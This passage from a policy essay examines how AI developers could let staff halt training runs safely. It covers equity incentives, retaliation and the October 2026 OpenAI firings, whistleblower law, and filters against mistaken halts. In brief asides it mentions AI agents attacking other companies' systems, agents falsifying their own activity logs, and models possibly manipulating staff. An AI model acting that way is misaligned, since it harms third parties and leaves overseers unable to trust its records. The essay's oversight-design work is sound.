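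Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010) quotes Dyck and colleagues' conclusion that employees mostly seem to lose by speaking up. The exception was fraud against the government, where the False Claims Act can give people who report it part of the recovered money. Employees exposed 38% of frauds where they could claim such a reward and 18% where they could not. (Both figures are above the overall 17%, so they must come from a slightly different count.) An earlier draft, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), found that the rewards did not lead to more frivolous lawsuits.

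This suggests that a personal reward can overcome some reluctance to act. But the study covers only frauds that came to light, so it cannot show how many employees knew about a fraud and said nothing. Halting also differs from reporting a fraud, because the fraud has already happened, documents can prove it, and the recovered money pays for the reward. A halt that prevents a disaster recovers no money to pay one.

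Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, compared option grants at companies accused of misreporting their finances with grants at similar companies and with the same companies' grants in other years. The 663 accused firms, sampled from 1996 to 2011, granted 14% more options while allegedly misreporting, according to Fortune (2017). Among the accused firms, those that granted ordinary staff more options were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations.

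Call and colleagues think managers use options to discourage staff from speaking up, since exposing misreporting would lower the share price. A published critique, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, calls the evidence "largely circumstantial" and finds it puzzling in several respects. For example, growing companies might both grant more options and face more pressure to inflate their results, even if the options silenced nobody.

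The effect may also be weaker for most Anthropic staff than for the employees in the study. An option to buy at $2.91 is worth about $80 when the share price is $83, so a 10% fall in the price reduces its value by about 10%. The same fall would wipe out a new employee's whole gain on an option to buy at $75. Someone who joined shortly before the listing could therefore have less money at stake than an early employee but fear a halt more.

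Shares might even encourage staff to speak up if they have to keep the shares. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* makes this argument on the grounds that long-term shareholders benefit when someone stops a fraud early. It also cites a study by Rose, Brink and Norman, who found that stock that could be sold freely made whistleblowing less likely. Outside scrutiny may help too. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that companies manipulated their earnings more when they gave ordinary staff more options, but the link was weaker under closer monitoring.

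### Staff who want to keep building

Executives may resist halts because they fear losing the people who build the models. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum post, argues that these employees have high status, long-standing connections and knowledge that rivals would pay for. If a pause leaves them with little to do, they could move to a company that has not paused. The paused company would lose its lead, and the danger would move elsewhere. The post compares the possible backlash against a pause to the one at OpenAI when the board fired Sam Altman. Its author admits to knowing almost nothing about how these companies run themselves.

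Owning shares probably makes staff less likely to leave in large numbers. Hill's chief executive said that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. This effect may weaken as employees sell their shares. Some researchers want a pause, so a company could also anger its staff by refusing one.

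The post suggests warning staff when a pause is likely, keeping a current plan to move them to other work, and offering paid leave, possibly for several years. Warning staff doesn't help when a hazard is sudden, but paid leave is affordable for a short halt. On the earlier figures, paying 300 people $3,000 a day for a month costs $27 million, an eighth of the cost of the idle chips.

One commenter proposed that every employee also have a "pause role", a safety project to join if work stops. Another pointed out that software companies move people between teams all the time, and that those who keep the servers running could carry on as before. But the most useful project depends on why the company halted, and pause roles would not keep people content through a years-long pause if rivals kept going.

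Commenters also wanted companies to pay staff mainly in cash and buy back employees' shares, so that a pause would not destroy their savings. OpenAI's buyback partly does this, but not everyone wants to sell. In a sale at Anthropic earlier in 2026, employees sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion of shares that investors reportedly wanted to buy, perhaps because they expected a better price after the listing.

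### Which incentives a company can change

Salaries and bonuses are the easiest incentives to fix. A company should pay the whole team's bonuses as if the halt had not happened, because colleagues who lost theirs would blame whoever called the halt. No bonus should depend on launching a model by a certain date.

The same goes for vesting. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that the dates when Anthropic staff may sell shares depend on financial results and the number of days since the listing, so a delayed launch does not delay anyone's sale. Requiring staff to keep some shares for longer would give them a stake in preventing later disasters, but it would also expose them more to a fall in the share price caused by a halt.

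No company can protect its staff from a fall in its share price. Making up for a 5% fall would cost Anthropic $11.6 billion, and nobody could tell how much of the fall the halt had caused.

A company should reward engineers for halts that were reasonable given what they knew at the time. Nearly all such halts will look like mistakes afterwards, so a company that rewarded only the ones that proved right would reward almost nobody. Promotion panels could count a well-reasoned halt as good work. The fraud research suggests that cash would be a stronger incentive, but a company should pay it only after reviewing the halt, because otherwise people could earn money by stopping harmless work.

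The company could also give some halt powers to people who own no shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a similar separation for its board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board through a class of stock that carries no right to profits. Employees get another class without profit rights that lets them vote on a few matters, but most of them also own ordinary shares, so they have money at stake when they vote. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees.

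Barring everyone who might call a halt from owning shares is impractical, since project staff see the hazards first and expect to be paid in shares. It is also unnecessary for an initial halt, which costs them little. It matters more that the people who decide whether to extend a halt own no shares, because a long halt could move the share price. A company needs only a few of these people and could pay them well in cash.

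## How can people who halt work be protected from retaliation?

Someone who halts work at an AI company would have to rely mainly on her contract for protection. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report a danger or violation, and very few protect a person who stops the work. Even where a law applies, the case usually depends on why the company acted against her, which outsiders can rarely establish.

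### What a company could do to her

The most obvious retaliation is to fire the person who halted the work. Most American employees work "at will", so a company can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid, and it can hide a forbidden reason by waiting a few months and giving a different one. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* describes a lawsuit in California by an engineer who claims that xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot, Grok.

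An employee who is fired usually loses her unvested shares as well as her job. If an engineer's $4 million of shares vest evenly over four years and the company fires her after one year, she loses $3 million. On the earlier figures, a one-day halt would reduce the value of $10 million of Anthropic shares by about $48. The risk of being fired is therefore a much stronger financial reason not to call a short halt than the risk to the share price.

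A manager can also retaliate against an employee who halted work without firing her, by keeping her off the next project. If the right to halt comes with access to a model, she loses that right too. She would struggle to prove that the exclusion was a punishment, because AI companies routinely restrict access to sensitive work for security reasons.

A company's legal threats can deter people from halting work even if the company would lose in court, because few people could afford to fight the case. The company could threaten to sue someone who halts work for the $7.2 million of chip time that a day's halt might waste, or for breaking a confidentiality agreement by explaining the halt to an outside evaluator.

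Foreign staff have more to lose from being fired because their right to stay in the country may depend on their job. A worker on an H-1B visa, the usual US visa for skilled foreign employees, generally has at most 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to disparage the company, and that those who refused risked losing vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused to sign. He risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He said he had given up the equity to be free to criticise OpenAI later, as Transformer reported in *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

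OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms in May 2024. It told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not. It also released them from the promise, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

Press coverage helped these employees more than the law, which Sayidali and colleagues say gave Kokotajlo little protection. The threat also worked without OpenAI carrying it out, because anyone who signed to protect their savings kept quiet afterwards. A company that wants staff to use a right to halt therefore has to remove such terms from its contracts, rather than just promise not to enforce them.

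Protecting vested equity also means letting people sell it. If OpenAI left someone out of the share sales it arranges, she might be unable to sell her shares for years.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information. The Standard named them as the researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had all been posting about AI safety in the preceding weeks. Korbak had written in September that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so.

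None of the three had halted any work. But an engineer deciding whether to call a halt would want to know how her employer treats staff who press safety concerns, and theirs is the best-documented recent case.

The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. While investigating the leak, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

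The researchers describe three different explanations:

- Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR while it investigated the agents' attack on Hugging Face. In a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. It gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added.
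- Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He said OpenAI told him that he was talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He says he had OpenAI's permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the proposal he shared.
- Wang said that OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. In her account, reported by Financial Express, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately.

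All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that the researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and alleged a breach of trust that went beyond what they had described. It denied that their safety concerns had influenced the decision and said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, which is hard to reconcile with what Wang says she was told.

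OpenAI has not disclosed what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which policy they broke. It says it generally keeps employment matters private.

Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, they asked what the three researchers had shared, why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, and the researchers do not appear to have sued.

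Korbak had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but that has not happened. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November that METR was one of four outside organisations that would assess OpenAI's models from inside the company.

Staff still cannot talk freely to all of these assessors. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, another of the four, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Someone afraid of their employer is unlikely to make contact on those terms. Apollo's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says Apollo cannot publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or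 Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

### Why motive is hard to prove

The public evidence is roughly consistent with OpenAI either punishing critics or enforcing its rules. It fired three outspoken people at once and gave vague reasons, which looks like retaliation, but the firings followed a leak and an investigation. Safety researchers who work with outside organisations also have more chances than most employees to mishandle information, so the same work could have led to both the criticism and a real breach.

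OpenAI's silence is also inconclusive, because a company would avoid giving details whether it had a bad motive, was protecting its secrets or was following legal advice. Even a specific reason may not settle the question. Mowshowitz recalls in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI fired in 2024, says the company told him exactly what he had done wrong. Aschenbrenner maintains that this was a pretext and that he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board.

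Sayidali and colleagues describe a similar dispute from January 2026, when OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denied. Both sides may believe their own account, and a manager who resents a critic may sincerely judge her other faults more harshly than he would judge the same faults in someone he liked.

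Colleagues have to decide how to act without knowing who is right. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that her company punishes people who cause trouble over safety. If being fired would cost her $3 million in unvested shares, her expected loss from calling a halt is $600,000, even if the company is innocent. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He is not a neutral witness, but frightened staff are unlikely to confirm his account publicly.

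A company with a good reason for firing someone needs a way to show that reason to somebody the staff trust. It also needs clear rules, so that staff know in advance what could get them fired. The three researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

### Which laws apply

Sayidali and colleagues point out that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law. The table lists the two California laws and one federal bill most relevant to AI companies, and the EU's whistleblower directive, which covers breaches of its AI Act.

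| Law and status | Who is covered | What they must reasonably believe | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers' employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | That the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the act | Reporting |
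| California Labor Code 1102.5, in force | Employees generally | That someone is breaking a law or regulation | Reporting, and refusing to take part in an illegal activity |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill still before Congress | Current and former employees and independent contractors | That AI technology is vulnerable to theft, someone has broken federal law, or the company has failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Reporting and helping investigators |
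| EU whistleblower directive, covering the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work | That the information is true and concerns a breach of the AI Act | Reporting |

SB 53 is the only one of the four that is both in force and written for AI companies, but it is narrow. A "catastrophic" risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk that a model would help someone kill 20 people would not meet that threshold. The act's main protections may not cover an engineer at all if her job is to keep the training software running.

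Section 1102.5 covers her whatever her job, and it is the only law in the table that protects a refusal to work. But what she refuses to do must be illegal, and a mistaken belief that it is illegal may not be enough. SB 53 helps a little because it requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a framework clearly forbids further training and managers order it anyway, an engineer could refuse to help on the grounds that the order is unlawful. Her colleagues could still continue the training, though, and the leading frameworks leave so much to executives' discretion that clear breaches will be rare.

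The federal bill has a better test of danger. Many of the worst AI risks are not illegal, and the bill would let an employee report a "substantial and specific" danger without identifying a law the company had broken. But the company must also have failed to respond appropriately. AIWI, which campaigns for AI whistleblowers, wants to remove this condition because it could give employees a second thing to prove. The condition would be especially hard to meet for someone who calls a halt, because an engineer who stops a run two minutes after seeing a problem has not given the company time to respond.

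The bill also does not treat stopping work as a protected act. As introduced, US Congress' *AI WBPA* (2025) lists acts such as giving information to regulators or members of Congress, and testifying in or assisting an investigation. Its sponsors were thinking mainly of disclosure. When they introduced it, the Office of Senator Chris Coons complained in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) that severance and nondisclosure agreements discouraged AI staff from going to the government.

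Congress has not passed the bill. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported that Senator Chuck Grassley tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November. He and Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still negotiating the contents of the defence bill at the start of December.

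A federal law could also weaken state laws. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes a House draft from June 2026 that combined whistleblower protections with a three-year block on state regulations aimed at AI development. Depending on its wording, the block could override parts of SB 53. One of the draft's two sponsors has since been reworking another bill so that it would override only state AI laws less strict than the bill itself.

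The EU directive covers the widest range of people and puts more of the burden of proof on the employer. Once an employee shows that she reported a breach and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it had other, justified grounds for treating her that way. But the directive protects her only if she reported a breach of the AI Act, not just a danger, and it may be of little use to an engineer employed in San Francisco.

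### Could a halt count as a report?

An engineer's lawyer could argue that calling a halt is a way of reporting a hazard. In Hastings-Woodhouse's protocol, the engineer sends a written justification within the hour. That justification could be a protected report if it describes a danger that the law covers and goes to someone with authority to investigate. The company could reply that it fired her for interrupting the run, and would have fired anyone who did so without permission, whether or not they sent a report.

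That reply would be much weaker if the company had given her the right to halt in her contract, because she would then have broken no rule. The right would therefore make the existing laws on reporting more useful to her, even if no legislature changed them.

Two American laws come closer to protecting a halt. New York's Labor Law 740 covers an employee who refuses to take part in something she reasonably believes is a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if it is legal. Federal railway law, 49 U.S.C. 20109, goes further by barring a railway from punishing workers responsible for inspecting or repairing track or equipment if they refuse to authorise its use when it is hazardous. This protection applies only if the danger is imminent, there is no time to remove it through ordinary channels, and the worker has, where possible, told the railway first.

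An inspector who refuses to authorise equipment can keep it out of service for everyone, much like an engineer who blocks a release. Congress could adapt this wording for AI staff, but it would have to drop the imminent-danger requirement for blocked releases, since the harm from a released model may take months to appear.

### Why anonymity is weak protection for halts

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that surrogates raise objections for people who want to stay anonymous, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already allows. She favours this because fear of retaliation has often deterred people from using government dissent channels. Retaliation has occasionally happened even though most agencies formally prohibit it. A surrogate can work because a panel can judge whether a cooling pump is likely to fail without knowing who raised the question.

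Halting a run anonymously is much harder. Suppose eight engineers can see a worrying test result, and three of them are on shift when somebody stops the run at 2 a.m. Even without logs, their manager has a one in three chance of guessing who it was, and the logs will probably show whose account issued the command. The company cannot delete those logs, because it needs them to investigate the hazard and to detect sabotage.

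If a duty officer carries out every halt, the log shows only the officer's user account. But the officer still knows who called, and managers can ask which engineers had looked at the test result. A company determined to identify the caller may go further, as OpenAI did when it asked to see its researchers' phones.

Anonymity can also prolong a halt, because reviewers may need to ask the engineer what she saw. A surrogate can pass on their questions, but slowly, and the questions may be so specific that the answers identify her.

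A surrogate is more useful once the initial halt is over, because more people have seen the evidence by then and the surrogate could be speaking for any of them. A surrogate is also more useful for a pause request from someone outside the project, which leaves the run going while others review it. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, and a company could accept pause requests through it. For the initial halt, the company should keep the caller's name confidential but assume it will come out.

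### What a contract should guarantee

The protections should be in each employee's contract and share agreement, with a term that the company cannot weaken them without her consent. A company can rewrite an ordinary policy soon after a halt that annoys its executives. A workable clause would have these elements:

- It covers anyone who in good faith calls a halt, carries one out or refuses to end one early. It also covers people who report hazards or speak to an approved outside assessor, and it applies to contractors. The company gives up any claim against them for the cost of a halt.
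- The company bears the burden of proof. If it fires, demotes or excludes someone from projects within a year of a halt, it must give written reasons at the time. It must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the halt.
- Someone who disputes her dismissal goes back on the payroll until there is a ruling. The company may suspend her access to sensitive systems if it has documented grounds for suspecting a leak or sabotage.
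- The company can never cancel vested equity. Unvested equity keeps vesting until the ruling, and she can sell shares on the same terms as other staff. No exit agreement can stop her from discussing safety concerns, although she must still protect trade secrets.
- An outside adjudicator whom both sides accept rules within 90 days, with access to confidential evidence. The company pays for the process, including the employee's lawyer.

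The burden of proof could decide many cases. Suppose the adjudicator thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have fired an engineer even if she hadn't halted work. She would lose if she had to prove that the halt was more likely than not the reason she was fired, but under the clause she would win, because 60% falls well short of the clear and convincing evidence the company must provide. The drawback is that the company will sometimes have to keep or compensate people it had good reason to fire. California courts already apply this standard to employers under SB 53 and section 1102.5, once an employee shows that her report contributed to the decision.

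Interim reinstatement matters because lawsuits are slow. Legisletter's *S. 1792* notes that the federal bill would let a worker win her job back with double back pay, but the model she worried about could have been on sale for years before a court ordered this. At the earlier figure of $3,000 a day, keeping her on the payroll for 90 days would cost $270,000, less than 4% of the cost of the idle chips in a one-day halt. Staying on the payroll should also help with her visa, since the 60-day grace period usually starts after the last day of pay.

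Adjudication could become a problem if it resembled forced arbitration, which companies use to keep disputes out of public view. Sayidali and colleagues praise the federal proposals for barring agreements that commit staff to arbitration before any dispute arises. The employee should therefore be free to go to court instead, and the adjudicator should publish each ruling with the company's secrets removed.

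In a case like that of the three OpenAI researchers, an adjudicator could read the messages and the investigation file without making them public. She could also check whether the company had fired people for the same conduct who had never criticised the company.

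## How can mistaken and bad-faith halts be limited without deterring sound ones?

A company can limit the damage from mistaken halts mainly by keeping them short. Making a halt harder to call also discourages people who have seen a real hazard, so most controls should apply after work has stopped.

### How many mistaken halts to expect

Suppose a company gives 2,000 staff the right to call a halt, and each has a 0.1% chance a month of calling a mistaken one. The company should expect two mistaken halts a month, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. If a quick check catches nine in ten of these mistakes before work stops, the expected number falls to 0.2 a month and the chance of at least one to 18%. If only 200 of the staff have access to the model, limiting the right to them would have the same effect without a check.

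The percentages are calculated as if staff make mistakes independently. But one faulty test could alarm ten engineers on the same afternoon. Mistaken calls would still average two a month, but they would come in bunches, and ten calls about one run would stop it only once.

Two mistaken halts a month are affordable if they are short. For a run on 100,000 chips, two one-hour halts waste two of the month's 720 hours and cost at most $600,000, based on the earlier figures. Two day-long halts would cost up to $14.4 million.

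With hour-long halts, the quick check would save up to $540,000 a month, but it would sometimes clear a real hazard. Suppose that once every 100 months staff notice a hazard that could cause $10 billion of harm, and that a halt would avert half the harm. If the check wrongly clears one such hazard in 20, and nobody catches the mistake later, the average loss is $2.5 million a month, more than four times the saving. If such a hazard came up only once every 1,000 months, the average loss would be $250,000 a month and the check would be worth having.

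### Toyota's cord as a quick check

Toyota's car plants use a check of this kind. A worker who has a problem pulls the andon cord, a rope that runs along the production line, and a numbered light shows the team leader which workstation needs help. Toyota UK says that production continues if the worker and team leader can solve the problem in the time a car takes to pass through that workstation, and that otherwise the whole line stops. Miller's *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?* gives that time as 55 seconds at Toyota's plant in Kentucky.

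People often describe the andon cord as more drastic than it is. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that pulling it stops the line automatically, and the main text of Toyota UK's *Andon* gives the same description. When a reader asked about a conflicting description, the company replied that both were essentially correct, because the line stops if nobody fixes the problem in time.

The short delay also makes the stop safer. According to Lean Enterprise Institute's *Andon*, stopping the line at an arbitrary moment would interrupt everyone else's work and could cause assembly mistakes, so the line stops at a fixed position, where each worker has finished a job. Letting a training step finish and saving a checkpoint serves the same purpose.

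Reports differ on how often workers pull the cord. *The triumph of lean production*, a BBC report (Schifferes, 2007), gave a figure of 2,000 pulls a week at the Kentucky plant. Miller gives 5,000 a day, a figure he took from the plant's virtual tour. The two figures may refer to different years or count different things, but with a gap that large, the only safe conclusion is "thousands a week". Neither source reports how often the line stopped. Lean Blog (2012), describing a visit to a Toyota plant, reported that workers pulled the cords almost constantly and the line stopped once.

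Schifferes also reported that workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled their cord only twice a week, which he blamed on generations of mistrust between workers and managers. A low number of false alarms is therefore a poor measure of a halt system, because mistrust can also keep the number low.

The check needs people who are free to respond. The Toyota plant in the 2012 account had about one team leader for every eight workers. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026) describes how this can fail. An anonymous employee of Hino, a truck maker in the Toyota group, wrote in 2019 that team leaders were usually filling in for missing workers and could not help anyone else. At Dearborn, Ford created a team-leader role to answer the cord, then dropped it after the plant compared unfavourably with a sister plant that managed without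 one. An AI company could easily make the same mistake by cutting a duty officer who seems to have nothing to do most nights.

### Which AI hazards can wait?

Toyota's check is fairly safe because the line stops if nobody comes. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts works similarly. A check that lets work continue until someone confirms the danger would be much riskier, because a busy or reluctant reviewer could prevent a halt by doing nothing.

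If a model is still in training and nobody is using it, the company can take an hour, and usually a day, for a second look at a gradual rise in the model's knowledge of biology before deciding whether to halt. If a concern arises before a scheduled release, the company can delay the release while it checks.

In some cases, an engineer should stop the work before anyone reviews her reasons. If an agent is breaking into another company's computers or someone is copying the model's weights, even a brief check gives them more time to finish. A check may also be unsafe if the engineer suspects that the model is manipulating staff, because the reviewer might consult the same model.

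Even when there is time for a quick check, it can fail because the reviewer does not understand what she is looking at. The engineers who saw the unauthorised traffic at OpenAI in May 2026 did not grasp its significance until July, so someone with 15 minutes to review it would probably have cleared it. A reviewer should therefore clear an alarm only when she finds a harmless explanation that fits the evidence. If she finds neither a harmless explanation nor a harmful one, she should let the work stop.

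### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful people who want only the common good would call too many halts if each could call one alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the general reason. When several people can each take an action on their own, and each estimates its value with some error, the action happens if even one of them thinks it worthwhile. The highest estimate therefore decides, and it tends to be too high. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859, although many others could have done so and had not.

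If anyone can veto the work, the person with the lowest estimate of its value can stop it, just as any permanent member of the UN Security Council can block a resolution. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the mathematics is the same as when anyone can act alone, with the sign reversed.

Suppose the true value of continuing a training run is 1, and each engineer estimates that value with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is also 1. The run is worth continuing, but each engineer has a 16% chance of thinking it harmful. The chance of a mistaken halt is therefore 16% if one engineer can halt the run, and 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%, if any of five can.

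A 0.1% chance of error corresponds to a *V* of about 3, where the run is clearly worth continuing. The estimate of two mistaken halts a month is therefore based on easy cases, and there would be many more if the decisions were close. But each would do less harm, because stopping the run would lose little net value.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. People can share their evidence before acting. They can hold themselves to a higher standard by asking what it would mean if everyone else who could act had decided against it. Or they can defer to a vote or to one person the group chose. In the paper's model, a majority vote does almost as well as knowing the true value of the action.

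All three would delay an initial halt or make people more hesitant to call one. Bostrom and colleagues accept that their advice could make matters worse where people are already too reluctant to act alone. That seems likely here, given how rarely groups reported smoke in the experiment described earlier and how rarely Ford's workers pulled their cord. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, goes further, citing their concession that history does not clearly favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues reasonably answer that people may remember the mavericks who were right and forget those who did harm.

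An AI company can reverse a short halt but may not be able to reverse a release. The unilateralist's curse also makes release more likely across the industry, because when several companies could publish a similar model, the most optimistic one will go first. Letting cautious staff stop a release partly offsets this.

Bostrom and colleagues, however, think the unilateralist's curse is milder for reversible actions but does not disappear, since people waste effort undoing mistakes and may waste more by repeatedly reversing each other's actions. Twenty-four one-hour halts in a row cost as much as one that lasts a day. Some effects of a halt are permanent, such as harm to patients when a hospital loses access to a model, or the loss of a developer's lead during a month-long halt. One person can decide on the first hour of a training halt, but a group should decide on anything that lasts much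 longer.

### What counts as good faith

A person calls a halt in good faith if she believes that the work may cause serious harm and that stopping it could help, and does not knowingly misstate or hide what she has seen. She can be mistaken and can have other motives. An engineer who dislikes her manager and opposes the whole project still acts in good faith if she reports a break-in she believes is happening.

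A halt should be based on a reasonable belief, which is a stricter standard than good faith. Someone who misreads a graph and panics may be sincere but unreasonable. She needs training, and punishing her would make colleagues afraid to call a halt even when they have read the graph correctly.

| Case | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | An engineer mistakes a faulty test for a dangerous result | Thank her, resume the run and fix the test |
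| Disguised policy protest | An opponent of all frontier training reports an escape attempt he knows did not happen | End the halt, discipline him for lying and hear his objection separately |
| Sabotage | An employee invents a hazard to delay a rival team, or because a competitor is paying him | End the halt, suspend his access and investigate |
| Compromised account | An intruder stops a run with an engineer's password | Lock the account and check both the run and the intrusion before resuming |

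Protest is the hardest case to judge. An engineer who sincerely thinks that every large training run endangers the public could honestly call a halt every day. The right should therefore cover only hazards in a particular piece of work, and she should have to point to something that worries her about the run she halts. If she openly stops it because she thinks the company should not exist, she has not lied, but the reviewers can end the halt within minutes.

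A malicious engineer with access to a run can already corrupt its data or delete its checkpoints, which weakens sabotage as a reason to withhold the right to halt. Either act could do more damage than an hour's halt and be harder to trace. A false halt is visible at once, and the engineer must give an explanation that colleagues will check. At a listed company, an engineer might also call a false halt after betting on a fall in the share price, although an hour's halt would seldom move it.

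If a halt request may have come from a compromised account, the company should stop the run first and then confirm the caller's identity by phone or in person. It should not rely on the project's own records, because an intruder or the model may be able to alter them. *Who Can Say No?* recounts that OpenAI's agents falsified their own activity logs in July 2026.

### A request instead of a halt

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that projects that fear sabotage use pause requests, which the compliance or risk-monitoring team would review before any work stopped. A saboteur could then waste the reviewers' time but not stop the run.

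Review delays a halt. If it takes two hours, an agent that is attacking another company can continue for two more hours. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks whether this delay is acceptable depends on how quickly humans could lose control of a model. She mentions the possibility that an AI system could improve itself to far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes, which she calls speculative but not thoroughly rebutted. She adds that a point of no return could come earlier and with little notice. She therefore considers giving all staff the right to halt work immediately, with senior approval after an hour to limit sabotage, the most risk-averse policy.

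On the earlier figures, a false halt that lasts an hour costs at most $300,000, so a request system saves little each time it prevents one. The system makes most sense where stopping is dangerous, apart from its use for staff who cannot see the evidence. The company could also set a deadline after which an unanswered request becomes a halt, much like Toyota's cord.

### Which filters deter least

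Time limits probably deter honest staff least, and may even encourage them. An engineer will find it easier to call a halt that lasts an hour than one that lasts a month, because less of the company's money is at risk. The limit should be a deadline for the reviewers, and the halt should not end automatically if they miss it.

Requiring a written reason makes engineers only slightly less willing to halt if they can write it after the stop and in a few sentences. The requirement also makes lying riskier, because a saboteur has to put a false account on record.

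Requiring a second person's agreement before a halt can prevent many sound halts. Suppose an engineer who sees a real hazard has a 20% chance of calling a halt. If she needs a colleague's agreement and he agrees half the time, the chance of a halt falls to 10%, even if having to ask does not put her off. At 2 a.m. there may be nobody to ask. It is better to have a second person review the halt afterwards, and to require agreement beforehand only for switching off a model that customers depend on.

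A ban on repeat halts without new evidence mainly affects people who refuse to accept a decision. The ban should cover only evidence already reviewed, so that someone whose first halt was mistaken can still call another. The company should interpret "new" generously, counting a second engineer's independent observation or a repeat of the same odd behaviour, because the first person to notice a hazard may describe it badly. The duty officer should still carry out a repeat halt without debating it, and the reviewers can end it quickly if nothing has changed.

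A company should discipline someone over a halt only if they knowingly lied. Even this rule will worry honest staff a little. If an engineer would lose $3 million in unvested shares and sees a 1% chance that a panel will wrongly decide she lied, her expected loss from calling a halt is $30,000. The company should therefore require strong evidence of a lie before disciplining anyone, and an unnecessary halt is not evidence of one. *Who Can Say No?* recommends judging the decision rather than its outcome, and warns of the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. An engineer whose employer counted mistaken halts against her would likewise stop only the runs she was sure needed stopping.

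Informal reactions may deter people as much as any of these rules. Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) argues that a worker who pulls the cord faces social consequences immediately, while the consequences of staying silent come later and fall on nobody in particular. Whether she pulls it again depends on how her supervisor responds when she is wrong, especially twice in a row. Mark Graban, the consultant who writes Lean Blog, also thinks workers go quiet more often because nothing happened when they spoke up than because they are afraid. Whoever clears an alarm at an AI company should therefore tell the person who raised it what the check found.

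## Who decides when work may resume?

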